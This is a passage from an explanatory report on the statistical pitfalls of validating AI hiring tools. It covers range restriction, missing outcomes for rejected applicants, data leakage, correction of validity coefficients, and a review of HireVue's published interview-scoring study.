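Differences in experience among current employees can create a correlation between test scores and performance ratings that would not appear among applicants. Suppose an employer tests 100 veterans and 100 newcomers. The veterans have learned things on the job that help on the test, so 70 of them score high, compared with 30 of the newcomers. Supervisors also rate 70 of the veterans and 30 of the newcomers as good. Across all 200 employees, high scorers are more likely than low scorers to have good ratings, but within each group they are not.

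Of the 100 high scorers, 70 are veterans and 30 are newcomers. Good ratings go to 49 of those veterans and 9 of those newcomers, for a total of 58. The same calculation for the 100 low scorers gives 42. The study therefore finds a correlation of 0.16 between score and rating, which comes entirely from time in the job. Applicants for an entry-level post have spent no time in it, so the correlation among them is zero.

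People who failed at the job are often missing from the data as well. At the consumer goods company in Mexico, 64% of the new hires in the data had left within 90 days, so a study of employees with a year's service there would exclude most of the people the company wanted to screen out. This can hide a tool's strengths as easily as its weaknesses, because the study could not show that a test was good at spotting early leavers.

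Testing people as they start work, as the Mexican platform did, removes the effect of experience and keeps the early leavers in the data. It doesn't reproduce the pressure of applying, because the new hires already had the job when they answered. Alidaee and colleagues also scored 172,242 later applications with their models, but they had no retention outcomes for those applicants. They then trained pairs of models on separate halves of the same employer's new hires and compared how each pair ranked the later applicants. The rankings correlated at only 0.38 to 0.45, so an applicant's position depended a good deal on which new hires were in the training data.

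Only a study that tests applicants also accounts for motivation, and its main drawback is the time it takes. Ninety days is long enough to learn something about a warehouse job that most people leave quickly. A study of engineers or managers might take a year or two.

### Missing outcomes for rejected applicants

Even a study that tests applicants can measure job performance only for those who were hired. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) calls this the selective labels problem. A model can be trained only on people whose outcomes are known, and in hiring, earlier decisions determined who those people are. The people making those decisions often knew things that aren't in the data, such as how an interview went.

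*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) studied 88,666 applications to a large US company for jobs in business and data analysis. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants at the résumé stage, and only 10% of interviews led to a hire. At those rates, about one application in 200 produces an employee whose work anyone can measure.

Range restriction usually makes a tool look worse than it is, but the lack of performance data on rejected applicants can also make a tool look better. Suppose 100 people with a degree and 100 without one apply for a job, and half of each group would do it well. The employer hires everyone with a degree. It hires only 20 of the others, chosen by an interviewer who is a good judge, and 16 of them do well. A tool that favors applicants without a degree would then look accurate in the employer's records, because 80% of the hires without a degree did well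 and only 50% of those with one did, even though having a degree made no difference among the applicants.

Among the 120 hires, 80% of those without a degree succeed, compared with 50% of those with one. The interviewer's impressions aren't in the data, so a model learns that lacking a degree predicts success. The correlation between lacking a degree and succeeding is zero among applicants but 0.22 among hires, which is similar to some of the figures vendors advertise. The 0.22 will tend to hold up when the vendor tests the model on hires left out of training.

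*Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) describes a related case in which a biased manager sets a higher bar for Black applicants. An algorithm trained on the resulting hires will predict higher productivity for Black applicants the more biased the manager was. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* describes a case with the opposite result, where training only on the women an employer hired understates women's performance relative to men's. The direction of the error depends on how the employer selected people in the past, which the vendor may know little about.

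Li and colleagues studied whether an algorithm would pick better people to interview than the recruiters had. They measured this by whether the company hired the person, but they could see that only for people who had been interviewed. They tried three ways to deal with this limitation.

The simplest test was to look only at people who had been interviewed and check whether the company hired more of the high scorers, which it did. But the recruiters might already have removed the worst applicants, and this comparison doesn't count that screening in their favor.

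The researchers also estimated results for all applicants by giving extra weight to interviewed applicants who resembled those who weren't interviewed. By this estimate, the company would have hired 32% of the people a conventional model selected, compared with 10% of those the recruiters selected. The method assumes that the data include everything important the recruiters saw. This is fairly plausible here, because the recruiters never met the applicants at this stage. However, they could see which university an applicant had attended, while the data recorded only broad facts about the university, such as its rank.

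For the last approach, Li and colleagues relied on the company's random assignment of applicants to recruiters, some of whom were stricter than others. If recruiters could spot good qualities missing from the data, the applicants whom strict recruiters let through should have done better afterwards than those whom lenient recruiters let through, but they did not. The three methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement makes the finding much more believable than any one of them would alone.

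The more thorough remedy is to observe what happens to some people who would normally be rejected, as some field experiments have done. Li and colleagues simulated a mild version, which they call exploration. Their second model gave extra credit to candidates whose prospects were uncertain, so that the company would learn from interviewing them. The estimated hiring rate was 27% instead of 32%, or about five fewer hires per 100 interviews. The simulation also shows that a company can miss good candidates by sticking to familiar ones. Under the conventional model, the share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic fell from 9.4% to 4.2%, while with exploration it rose to 24.3%.

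### Predicting the recruiter instead of the work

Li and colleagues define a high-quality applicant as one who meets the company's own hiring criteria and accepts the job. This is a sensible target for deciding whom to interview, because interviews take up skilled employees' time. But it measures the company's approval, so it isn't evidence that the people selected work well. A model trained on recruiters' choices can score well on this measure just by agreeing with recruiters.

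An audit of a résumé-screening model reportedly found that the two strongest signs in a candidate's favour were being named Jared and having played lacrosse at high school. Playing lacrosse might well have predicted who got hired, perhaps because it goes with a certain social background, without making anybody better at the job.

A tool that matches one judge's decisions may not even predict the next judge's. Li and colleagues trained a model to imitate the recruiters by predicting whom they would choose to interview. Among people who got an interview, the model's scores had almost no relation to whom the company then hired, and the slight relation seemed to be negative. Range restriction probably weakened the relation, since recruiters had already selected everyone in this comparison. Among the few hires with performance records, scores from the models trained on hiring outcomes appeared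 to correlate better with ratings and promotions than the imitation model's scores did, though Li and colleagues describe this evidence as noisy.

Scores from HireVue's interview software correlate at 0.69 with those of its trained human raters. Suppose the raters' scores correlate with job performance at 0.3. If the software's disagreements with the raters are unrelated to performance, its scores will correlate with performance at 0.69 × 0.3, or about 0.21.

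To avoid circularity, a study needs an outcome that the original judges did not influence, such as sales, output or error rates, but many jobs don't produce such numbers. Length of stay is easy to record, but someone may stay for years because they can't find another job. Supervisors' ratings are also judgments, though they at least concern work the supervisor has seen. Raghavan and colleagues point out that these ratings can be biased against minorities, and they doubt that anyone can define an objective measure of a good employee. An employer may have to use two or three imperfect measures and see whether they agree.

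### Supervisors who have seen the score

A study that relies on supervisors' ratings can go wrong if the supervisors know how the software scored each person. Psychologists call this a contaminated criterion, because the score has influenced the outcome it is supposed to predict. A supervisor who has read that a new employee was "highly recommended" may forgive an early mistake that would count against someone else.

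Even a small effect can make a useless tool look accurate. Suppose the scores are unrelated to performance, but supervisors raise their ratings by a quarter of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of score. On a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, that is a fifth of a point, which nobody would notice in a single appraisal. The study will show a correlation of 0.24.

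Switching to sales figures may not help. If a manager gives the high scorers the best territories or more training, they will sell more, so even accurate sales figures won't be a fair test of the software. Length of stay can be affected too, because managers may give a promising recruit longer to improve before letting them go.

The Mexican data avoid most of this. The employers kept hiring as usual while the platform collected answers and outcomes, and Alidaee and colleagues excluded anyone who already had a score from the platform. An employer can do the same by letting no one see the scores until it has recorded the outcomes, but it then goes months without using a tool it has paid for. An employer that wants to use the tool sooner can show the scores to recruiters and hide them from supervisors. This prevents the scores from influencing supervisors' ratings, but it brings back range restriction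 and leaves the outcomes of rejected applicants unknown.

This is much easier to do before a tool goes live. Once scores are in the recruitment file, an employer can't be sure who has read them, which makes a later follow-up of the people it hired harder to interpret.

### Before-and-after stories

Many client stories on vendors' websites contain no coefficient, only an account of a company that bought the software and then saw turnover fall or sales rise. Even when accurate, these stories are weak evidence about the tool, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. The company might have raised pay in the same year. People also tend to quit less when unemployment rises, however they were hired.

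Timing alone can produce an apparent improvement. Suppose many employers each have yearly turnover that averages 40% in the long run and varies by about 5 percentage points through luck. In any given year, the 20% of employers with the highest turnover will average 47%. If those employers then adopt a screening tool, their turnover will average 40% the following year even if the tool picks applicants at random, and the vendor can truthfully report a 15% reduction.

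Vendors also choose which clients to write about. Even if none of 20 clients had just had a bad year, turnover at the luckiest one would drop by about 13 points by chance alone.

Comparing clients with companies that didn't buy the tool isn't much better, because employers differ so much. In the Mexican data, 66% of new hires at the coffeehouse chain stayed beyond 90 days, compared with 36% at the consumer goods company, and neither company was using the platform's scores yet.

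Li and colleagues say that the ideal comparison would assign screening methods at random. A retailer could use the scores in a randomly chosen half of its branches and hire as usual in the rest. If that is impractical, it could introduce the tool in some branches six months before the others and compare them during that time. Either approach requires many hires. To detect a fall in turnover from 40% to 35% with reasonable confidence, the retailer would need nearly 1,500 new employees in each half. A supermarket chain could hire that many, but a firm that hires 30 people a year would need about 100 years.

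### When the employer is small

Practitioners reply that few clients have the data to meet these standards, and that ordinary hiring relies at least as much on unrepresentative experience. Raghavan and colleagues are sympathetic. Employers let managers conduct interviews without asking them for a validity coefficient.

This is a fair defence against the charge of carelessness, but it doesn't make the evidence any stronger. A vendor that quotes an AUC is making a claim about measurement, whereas most people will treat a manager's liking for a candidate as the opinion it is.

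A small employer usually gets a test built on data from other companies. Raghavan and colleagues note that pooling data reduces the influence of chance but makes the test a poorer match for the employer's own needs. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 pymetrics models that served positions at more than one company, so companies share models even when the vendor is known for custom ones.

How well a shared model works probably depends on the job, but the Mexican study is discouraging. All three employers used the same 42 questions to hire for fairly low-skilled work. The models ranked the same applicants in almost unrelated orders, with correlations between −0.07 and −0.11, and Alidaee and colleagues report that each model was no better than chance at the other employers. A study of three companies in different industries can't show that sharing never works, since two coffee chains might have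 more in common than a coffee chain and a delivery business. But an employer shouldn't assume that a result from elsewhere applies to its own staff because the job titles are similar.

Vendors are better placed than their clients to fix this. A vendor with a hundred clients in the same trade could track the hires at all of them and report each company's results separately, so that prospective clients could see how much the results vary. An employer with only a dozen people in a job can still ask applicants to do a sample of the work and judge it directly. It can also treat any score it buys as untested for its own jobs.

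## How statistical choices inflate reported validity

Even when an employer supplies the right people and a sensible measure of performance, the analysis can produce a misleading number. Analysts decide which features (measured inputs, such as reaction time in a game or how often a candidate says "we") go into the model, how to test it, whom to leave out and what to adjust for. Each decision can raise the reported validity coefficient without making the tool any better.

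### Finding patterns in noise

Overfitting is easiest to see in data that contain no real pattern. Suppose an analyst has performance ratings for 50 employees and fills in 1,000 features for each employee by rolling dice. The features have nothing to do with performance, but most will correlate slightly with the ratings by chance. With 50 employees, these chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.14 (1 ÷ √49), so the great majority lie between −0.28 and 0.28. About one in a thousand is stronger than 0.45 in either direction, so the analyst can expect the strongest of the 1,000 correlations to be about 0.45.

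The analyst now builds a model:

1. Rank the features by the strength of their correlation with the ratings and keep the top ten. Ignoring plus and minus signs, these ten correlations run from about 0.36 to 0.45 and average 0.39.
2. Reverse any feature with a negative correlation, so that high values always go with high ratings.
3. Put the ten features on the same scale and add them up to give each employee a score.
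4. Correlate the scores with the ratings.

The result is about 0.8. It is much higher than 0.39 because the ten chance matches add up, while the rest of the variation in each feature largely cancels out. The model appears to account for nearly two-thirds of the differences in performance. When it scores 50 new people, the correlation averages zero because their features are still dice rolls.

Most of the false accuracy comes from the search for features. If the analyst had picked ten features at random and fitted an ordinary regression, chance alone would explain about 20% of the variation (10 ÷ 49, the number of features divided by one less than the number of employees). That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45.

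With 500 employees instead of 50, the strongest of the 1,000 chance correlations falls to about 0.15. Adding features makes chance findings worse, and once a regression has as many features as employees, it can reproduce every rating exactly, whatever the ratings are. Commercial models can have many features, and one example model in the HireVue white paper by Leutner and colleagues has 13,335. Besides cross-validation, HireVue uses regularization, which limits the weights a model can give its features. Both are standard precautions, and they work if the analyst applies them properly.

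A wide search can also find real patterns that a simpler method would miss. *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning* (Campion, 2025), a favourable review of these tools, gives the example of personality traits that hurt job performance at both extremes. Very outgoing people may do as badly in a job as very reserved ones, and an ordinary correlation would show no relation. But a chance pattern looks the same as a real one in the data that produced it, so the analyst has to check it on people whose data were not used to build the model.

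### When test data leak into the model

Cross-validation is supposed to check how well a model predicts for people it wasn't built on when there are too few people for a separate test. With 50 employees, for example, the analyst would build the model on 40 and test it on the other ten, then repeat the process with a different ten until every employee has been in a test group.

Cross-validation overstates a model's accuracy if the analyst picks the ten best of 1,000 features using all 50 employees before splitting them into groups. Each round still fits the model on 40 people and tests it on the other ten, but the features were chosen partly because they happened to match those ten people's ratings, so they will match them again in the test. To avoid this, the analyst has to start from all 1,000 features in every round and choose the best ten using only the 40 people in the training groups.

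| How the analyst tests the dice-roll model | Reported correlation | Correlation in new people |
|---|---|---|
| On the same 50 employees | about 0.8 | 0 |
| Chooses features on all 50, then cross-validates | about 0.8 | 0 |
| Chooses features again within each round of cross-validation | about 0 | 0 |

A vendor could truthfully describe either of the last two procedures as "cross-validated".

This mistake is one form of leakage, and scientists make it often. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, their running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. Reviewers found that features had been chosen on the training and test data together in 48 of 71 clinical epidemiology papers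 and 23 of 41 genomics papers. The list doesn't cover hiring tools and includes only fields where someone had already found errors, so it can't show how common leakage is in vendors' studies. But even trained researchers who publish their methods make this mistake, and vendors seldom publish theirs in comparable detail.

Kapoor and Narayanan's categories also cover features that the model should not have been given because they are proxies for the outcome. A model that predicts who will stay for a year would appear very accurate if one of its inputs were the number of training courses completed, since people who leave in the second month complete very few. But applicants have no such record when they apply. Duplicate records can also inflate measured accuracy. If someone worked at two branches and appears twice in the data, the model may train on one record and be tested on the other.

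Data leakage can greatly change a study's conclusions. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined four prominent papers on forecasting civil wars, in which complex machine-learning models appeared to beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. After they corrected the leakage, the complex models did not perform meaningfully better. According to Princeton University, nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers. The same must be true of a vendor's technical report, so an employer who wants to rule out leakage needs someone to inspect the code and data.

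### Leaving out the middle

Some employers find it easier to name their best and worst people than to rate everybody. If a study then compares only those two groups, the correlation rises, because the remaining employees differ more in performance than the workforce does. The size of the effect depends on the ratio of the two spreads:

new r = U × r ÷ √(1 + (U² − 1) × r²)

If performance follows a bell curve and a study keeps only the top and bottom quarters of performers, the standard deviation of performance is 1.36 times that of the full group, and a true correlation of 0.20 rises to 0.27. If the study keeps only the top and bottom tenths, the correlation rises to about 0.35.

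When testing people is expensive, comparing the extremes is an economical way to find out whether a score has any relation to performance. But it is a mistake to quote the result as the tool's validity coefficient, because most applicants will perform somewhere between the extremes, and the tool has to sort them as well.

The AUC also depends on how a study divides employees into better and worse performers. In HireVue's 2021 table of client studies, the study of call-centre sales staff has a correlation of 0.25 and an AUC of 0.71. With that correlation, comparing the better and worse halves would give an AUC of about 0.61. An AUC of 0.71 would fit a comparison of roughly the top and bottom 15%. Alternatively, the correlation might come from two groups of very unequal size, which would make it low relative to the AUC. Leutner and colleagues don't explain how the company formed the groups,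 so readers can't tell which number is the better guide.

### Correcting an observed correlation

Researchers also raise coefficients deliberately, to undo known distortions. Supervisors' ratings are noisy, which lowers any correlation with them. To estimate how well scores track performance itself, researchers divide by the square root of the reliability of the ratings:

corrected r = observed r ÷ √(reliability of the criterion)

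Analysts can then use the formula from the previous section to correct for range restriction. This time r is the correlation between test scores and job performance among employees, and U is the spread of test scores among applicants divided by the spread among employees.

The two corrections together can double a coefficient. For example, they raise an observed correlation of 0.15 to about 0.30 when the ratings have a reliability of 0.52 and applicants' scores are 1.5 times as spread out as employees' scores.

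| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Observed among employees | | 0.15 |
| Corrected for unreliable ratings | 0.15 ÷ √0.52 | 0.21 |
| Then corrected for range restriction | 1.5 × 0.208 ÷ √(1 + 1.25 × 0.208²) | 0.30 |

In the earlier example, in which an employer hires 100 of 500 applicants, a coefficient of 0.15 gives about 58 successes and one of 0.30 gives about 67. Honest reports of the same study could give either coefficient. The corrected coefficient, 0.30, is the better estimate if the two inputs to the correction are right, but too high if they aren't.

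### When a correction is legitimate

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give 18 pieces of advice on this in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. They think researchers should nearly always correct for unreliable performance measures, since all the common ones contain error. The reliability figure should come from comparing two people's ratings of the same employee. A single supervisor's ratings of punctuality, effort and teamwork tend to agree mostly because they reflect that person's overall opinion of the employee.

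Sales and output figures need a different check, for stability over time. In a study of supermarket cashiers, the number of items processed per minute correlated at 0.80 between one week and another. A four-week average had a reliability of 0.95, so it needed almost no correction.

The correction for unreliable supervisor ratings divides the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability, so a lower reliability estimate produces a bigger correction. An analyst who picks the lower of two estimates to be cautious will therefore report a higher validity. The correction also assumes that rating errors are random. If supervisors and the software both consistently give higher scores to confident talkers, the correction will enlarge a correlation that partly reflects this shared bias.

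Correcting for range restriction requires a believable figure for the spread of scores among applicants. *Predictive validity of admission tests and educational attainment on preclinical academic performance*, a study of medical school admissions, had this figure for all the applicants as well as for those who enrolled, and used a version of the correction that allows for selection on several measures at once.

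An employer's hiring rate is no substitute for these data. A company that hires half its applicants has not necessarily hired the half with the highest test scores, because managers weigh many other things. The simple formula strictly applies only when the test score alone decided who got the job, which is very rare. Other versions cover more realistic cases, but they need additional information about how the company hired.

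Sackett and colleagues suggest a practical way to get the missing figure. While testing current employees, the company can give the same test to a batch of applicants and ignore their scores when hiring. If it can't do that, they advise making no correction and telling the client that the coefficient is probably an underestimate.

### The dispute over the benchmark figures

Disagreement about when to correct coefficients has changed the best-known figures in the field. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarised 85 years of research on selection methods using meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. They reported only corrected coefficients. Cognitive tests, which measure general mental ability, and structured interviews both had coefficients of 0.51. Other researchers have cited the paper more than 6,500 times.

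In 2022 Sackett and colleagues published a revision that lowered most of the validity figures. They objected mainly to how earlier researchers had corrected for range restriction. Few studies report how much applicants' scores varied, so those researchers had taken the average correction from the studies that did and applied it to the rest. The studies that reported it were mostly predictive ones, in which employers had often used the test to hire people and so had narrowed the range of scores considerably. But about 80% of the studies were concurrent, and their participants had usually got the job some other way. Sackett and colleagues calculated that this narrows the range of scores on a new test very little.

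| Method | 1998 | 2022 | Exceeded in about 90% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Life-history questions with statistical scoring | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Work samples | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive tests | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Integrity tests | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
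| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

The last column matters as much as the averages. Structured interviews have the highest average validity, but an employer who adopts them could reasonably get a validity anywhere from 0.18 to 0.66, depending on the job, the quality of the questions and the measure of performance.

In *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (2023), Oh, Mendoza and Le object that making no correction amounts to assuming that scores vary as much among employees as among applicants. For cognitive tests, they say, the spread among employees is typically around 70% of the spread among applicants, which makes U about 1.4. Sackett and colleagues think U is usually 1.1 or less in concurrent studies. With the observed 0.15 from the example above, a U of 1.4 gives a final figure of 0.29, while a U of 1.1 or less gives at most 0.23.

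The critics also cite older meta-analyses in which predictive and concurrent studies produced similar uncorrected correlations. If hiring had narrowed the range of scores much more in the predictive studies, those studies should have shown lower correlations. The argument is reasonable, but the two kinds of study differ in other ways that could hide the effect, such as how hard people try on the test and how much they exaggerate.

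In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023), Sackett and colleagues replied that they favour correction whenever the necessary information is available. They accept that some concurrent studies have serious range restriction, but think such studies are uncommon. *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* questions that judgment because employers have long regarded mental ability as important, so many people in those studies may have been hired partly for it. The commentary also faults the revision for not accounting for job complexity.

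Some of the disagreement is about which measure of job performance to use, rather than how to correct the correlations. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* describes US Army research in which mental ability correlated only 0.15 with ratings by supervisors and peers, but 0.65 with general soldiering proficiency, both corrected for range restriction. Cognitive tests may be much better at predicting what people can do than how their colleagues rate them. Sackett and colleagues similarly distinguish someone's best performance under observation from their typical performance over months.

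Newer data have lowered the figure for cognitive tests further. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) pooled 153 samples from this century, totaling 40,740 people, and found an average of 0.16 before correction and 0.22 after. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates*, examined 649 coefficients from four periods and also found a steep fall, which they attribute to rising education. People who apply for the same job now tend to have similar qualifications, so their mental ability varies less than it used to. They conclude that researchers overcorrected by assuming that applicants vary as much as the national population, and that the proper correction is now minimal in about 75% of cases.

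That weakens the critics' position, although Oh and colleagues had proposed reducing the national figures before using them. *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) supports continuing to use the tests in hiring and admissions. A recent meta-analysis of tests for health professionals, *Validity of constructed‐response situational judgement tests in health professions education*, describes the size of the right correction as still in dispute. Sackett's approach would raise an uncorrected correlation by up to 30%, while critics argue for increases of 30% to more than 70%.

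For cognitive tests in today's jobs, the older validity estimate of 0.51 looks out of reach on either side's assumptions. Recent studies average 0.16. Correcting that average for a rating reliability of 0.6, and using the critics' own ratio of 1.4 between the spread of applicants' scores and that of employees' scores, gives about 0.29. Reaching 0.51 would take a ratio of 2.8. Defending the older estimate therefore requires either measuring performance some other way or disregarding the recent studies.

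The choice of figures affects how much validity employers lose by dropping a cognitive test. Sackett and colleagues calculated the combined validity of six selection methods, with and without a cognitive test. On the old figures, dropping the test cut validity from 0.66 to 0.46, so employers had a strong reason to keep it even though it produces larger differences between Black and white applicants than the other methods do. On the new figures, dropping it cut validity only from 0.61 to 0.56.

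### Which figures vendors still cite

HireVue's white papers use the 1998 review, but both date from 2021, before the revision. Liff, Bane and Yarbrough (2021), in *Science-Backed Hiring*, reproduce its figures in a chart, with 0.51 for structured interviews. (The chart also gives 0.51 for work samples, where the original has 0.54.)

Some other companies have less excuse for omitting the revision, and others have updated their pages. Plum, which sells tests of personality and mental ability, explains the 1998 review in an undated article on its website, Schneider's *Schmidt & Hunter (1998) Meta-Analysis Explained*. The article gives a validity of 0.51 for cognitive ability and doesn't mention the revision. In *What are ability tests, and why are they so powerful for hiring?*, written for the vendor Test Partnership, Schwencke calls ability tests the strongest single predictor of job performance,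 citing a 2016 update by Schmidt and two colleagues.

Criteria Corp's *Understanding the Latest Scientific Findings on Employee Selection* prints the old and new figures side by side and tells customers that the best methods probably predict job performance less well than the profession had believed. In *Revisiting the validity of different hiring tools*, van der Westhuizen and Radičević say that the vendor TestGorilla based its assessment practices on the 1998 findings for many years, and they now advise customers to use cognitive tests "judiciously". Both companies sell such tests, so they had a commercial reason not to publicize the weaker results.

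Academics can also be slow to replace old estimates. Campion describes machine-learning tools as comparable in validity to mental ability tests, for which he gives about 0.20 uncorrected and 0.40 corrected, citing a 2007 source. The uncorrected figure is close to the recent average, but the corrected one is nearly twice the 0.22 in the newest meta-analysis.

Comparisons of validity coefficients go wrong most easily when one is corrected and the other is not. Leutner and colleagues call HireVue's results, including an uncorrected 0.42 for technology sales staff, comparable to published figures for structured interviews, which are corrected. This puts HireVue at a disadvantage, as would comparing the uncorrected 0.24 from its later peer-reviewed paper with the 0.42 for structured interviews. A vendor gains an advantage if it corrects its own coefficient but not a competitor's.

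### Reporting the best of many results

The techniques above inflate the result of a single study, but a vendor with many clients can get an impressive figure without them by running many studies and showing only the best. If a useless tool has 20 clients, each with 100 hires and five measures of success, such as ratings, sales, attendance, length of stay and customer feedback, the vendor can calculate 100 correlations, all of them noise. If the measures are unrelated to each other, the highest correlation will be about 0.25, and two or three will be positive and statistically significant by the usual standard. The vendor can then publish a case study of the client and outcome with the highest correlation.

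Reporting only the best results also inflates the apparent validity of tools that do have some value. If the true coefficient is 0.10 at all 20 clients and the vendor uses the same outcome throughout, the five best results will average about 0.22. A table of those five would look like consistent evidence from several industries that the coefficient is about twice its true value.

A tool's validity differs between employers, so a vendor's best results come partly from luck and partly from conditions that suit the tool. A prospective client can't separate the two from a list of successes. The client needs the average validity and its spread across all the vendor's studies, including the failures.

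Trying many models on the same people has a similar effect. An analyst might cross-validate 30 versions of a model, all without leakage, and keep the one with the best result. That result is too optimistic because the analyst chose it for being high. Comparing versions is a normal part of building a model and need not involve any intent to deceive. The problem arises when the vendor also advertises the result used to choose the version.

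### Keeping the analysis honest

The most direct remedy is to set aside a group of people before looking at any correlations, score them once when the model is final, and report the result whatever it is. People hired after the developers finished the model are an even better test, because their data can't have leaked into it and because they show whether the patterns last. If the analyst revises the model after a disappointing result, the new version needs a new group.

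This does not address unpublished studies. The vendor can make those easier to detect by registering each analysis in advance, in a dated public record that names the criterion, the follow-up date, the rules for excluding people and the model version. Outsiders can then count the registered studies that were never reported.

Kapoor and Narayanan designed a form, the "model info sheet", on which researchers explain why their results are free of leakage. They say it can't prevent false claims but should make mistakes easier to spot. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* offers a broader reporting checklist. Verifying the answers still requires access to the code and data, and an employer could make that access a condition of the contract.

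Corrected coefficients should appear next to the uncorrected ones, along with the reliability and the ratio of spreads used to correct them. A reader who disagrees with either input can then easily redo the calculation. If a vendor quotes 0.30 but can't say how much its applicants' scores varied, the employer can remove the correction for spread and use 0.21.

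## Validation studies: how well scores track job performance

*Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, by Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, is probably the strongest published evidence for a commercial screening tool. The study compared scores from HireVue's interview software with job performance at five employers and found an average uncorrected correlation of 0.24. It appeared in 2024 in the *Journal of Applied Psychology*, a leading journal in the field. Four of the five authors worked for HireVue and the fifth for Utah State University.

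The authors offer the performance figures and the model inputs on request, so an outside researcher could recheck the correlations. Few vendors offer this. The interview questions and recordings stay private, and the authors did not register their analysis in advance.

### How HireVue built the models

The software scores 15 competencies, which are clusters of skills and habits such as adaptability, composure, problem solving and willingness to learn. HireVue trained the models to reproduce human ratings, as it did with its current interview software. Thirty people each rated about 2,500 recorded answers from real job applicants. Earlier researchers had mostly relied on students or paid volunteers, who have less reason to impress an interviewer.

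HireVue recorded which words appeared in the transcript of each answer and added 768 numbers from RoBERTa, a language model that takes account of a word's context. It then trained a separate model for each competency to estimate the raters' average score from these inputs. The largest model has 23,847 inputs, close to the 25,000 data points that HireVue advertised on its help pages. All but 768 of these inputs record whether the candidate said a particular word, and none describes the candidate's face or tone of voice.

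On answers left out of the training, the software's scores correlated with the raters' scores at an average of 0.66, ranging from 0.55 for team orientation to 0.74 for compassion. This is a good result, because the raters did not agree perfectly with one another. By the standard formulas, one additional trained rater's scores would have correlated with the existing raters' average at only about 0.55.

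The 0.66 may be slightly too high. Before building the models, HireVue fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict the raters' communication scores from interview transcripts. Liff and colleagues don't specify whether those transcripts included the answers later used for testing. If so, there was mild leakage of test data into training. This could not have affected the results at the five employers, because those samples were separate.

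HireVue also had data on people who applied more than once, typically about ten days apart. Across 181,745 pairs of scores, the correlation between first and second attempts averaged 0.72, ranging from 0.51 for safety and compliance to 0.82 for communication. In earlier research, human-scored interviews a year apart correlated at only about 0.3, though people have much more time to change in a year.

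### Job performance at five employers

| Job | Competencies scored | Study type | Criterion | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health-insurance sales, call centre | 1 | Predictive | Revenue relative to marketing spending | 228 | 0.27 |
| Call-centre work for a sporting-goods chain | 5 | Predictive | Quality score combining supervisors' evaluations, adherence to standards and customer surveys | 165 | 0.23 |
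| Customer service, insurance call centre | 5 | Concurrent | Customer satisfaction survey | 259 | 0.26 |
| Maintenance work, large manufacturer | 1 | Predictive | Supervisor's rating after 90 days | 292 | 0.20 |
| Customer service, insurance call centre | 2 | Predictive | Supervisor's rating after 90 days | 180 | 0.23 |

The models learned only from ratings of other people's interviews, not from performance data, so the correlations can't come from overfitting to job performance. With 1,124 people in total, the average correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.18 to 0.29, so the scores are very unlikely to be unrelated to performance. At a correlation of 0.24, the employer in the earlier example would get about 63 successes in 100 hires, compared with 50 if it hired at random.

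Liff and colleagues don't report whether supervisors had seen the scores. If they had, seeing them could have inflated the results in the three samples that used supervisors' judgments. But the two highest correlations are with sales revenue and customers' answers, which depend much less on a supervisor's opinion.

The average could also underestimate the correlation among applicants. In the last sample, the demographic records cover 12,118 applicants, but only 180 people had a performance rating. If the employer used the interview scores to choose among the applicants, range restriction would have lowered the correlation. Liff and colleagues did not correct for this because they knew too little about how the employers had used the scores. Sackett and colleagues advise making no correction in that situation.

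More worrying, the paper does not explain how its five employers were chosen, though HireVue says it has done more than 1,300 validation studies. The five results are also unusually close together. Even if the true correlation were the same at every employer, samples of this size would produce results this close only about 7% of the time, and results should vary more when employers measure performance in such different ways. The closeness could easily be luck, but a list of every employer where HireVue tested these models, with the results, would settle the question.

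Four of the five samples come from call centres. Call-centre staff mostly have to talk clearly to strangers, so an interview scored from its transcript has a lot in common with their work. The fifth sample, from a maintenance job, has the lowest correlation, but the gap is well within chance and the score came from a single question about safety. The study is encouraging for employers hiring call-centre staff, but it is weak evidence for hiring nurses, engineers or managers.

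### Software or a trained interviewer

Liff and colleagues compare their 0.24 with an average of 0.32 for structured interviews scored by people, in which every candidate gets the same questions and the interviewer uses a set scale. Both figures are uncorrected, so the comparison is fair, and the software does worse. In the earlier example, a coefficient of 0.32 would give about 68 successes in 100 hires instead of 63.

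However, the 0.32 is an average of 105 results from many jobs, and nobody rated the interviews at the five employers by hand, so it is unclear whether trained raters would have done better than the software there. Liff and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest that future studies collect both human and software scores.

The best argument for the software is that it can score every applicant. If a person needs half an hour to rate a video, rating 500 applicants takes 250 hours. Suppose an employer has only 100 hours, so it rates 200 videos picked at random and hires the 100 applicants with the highest ratings. If those ratings have a validity of 0.32, about 60 of the hires succeed. If the employer instead uses software with a validity of 0.24 to score all 500 and hires the top 100, about 63 succeed.

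The less accurate method does better here because it has more people to choose from. That advantage depends on the employer being unable to choose interviewees better than chance. An employer could also use the software to pick the 200 and have people interview them, which would probably work better than either method alone.

### Fifteen competencies or one general impression

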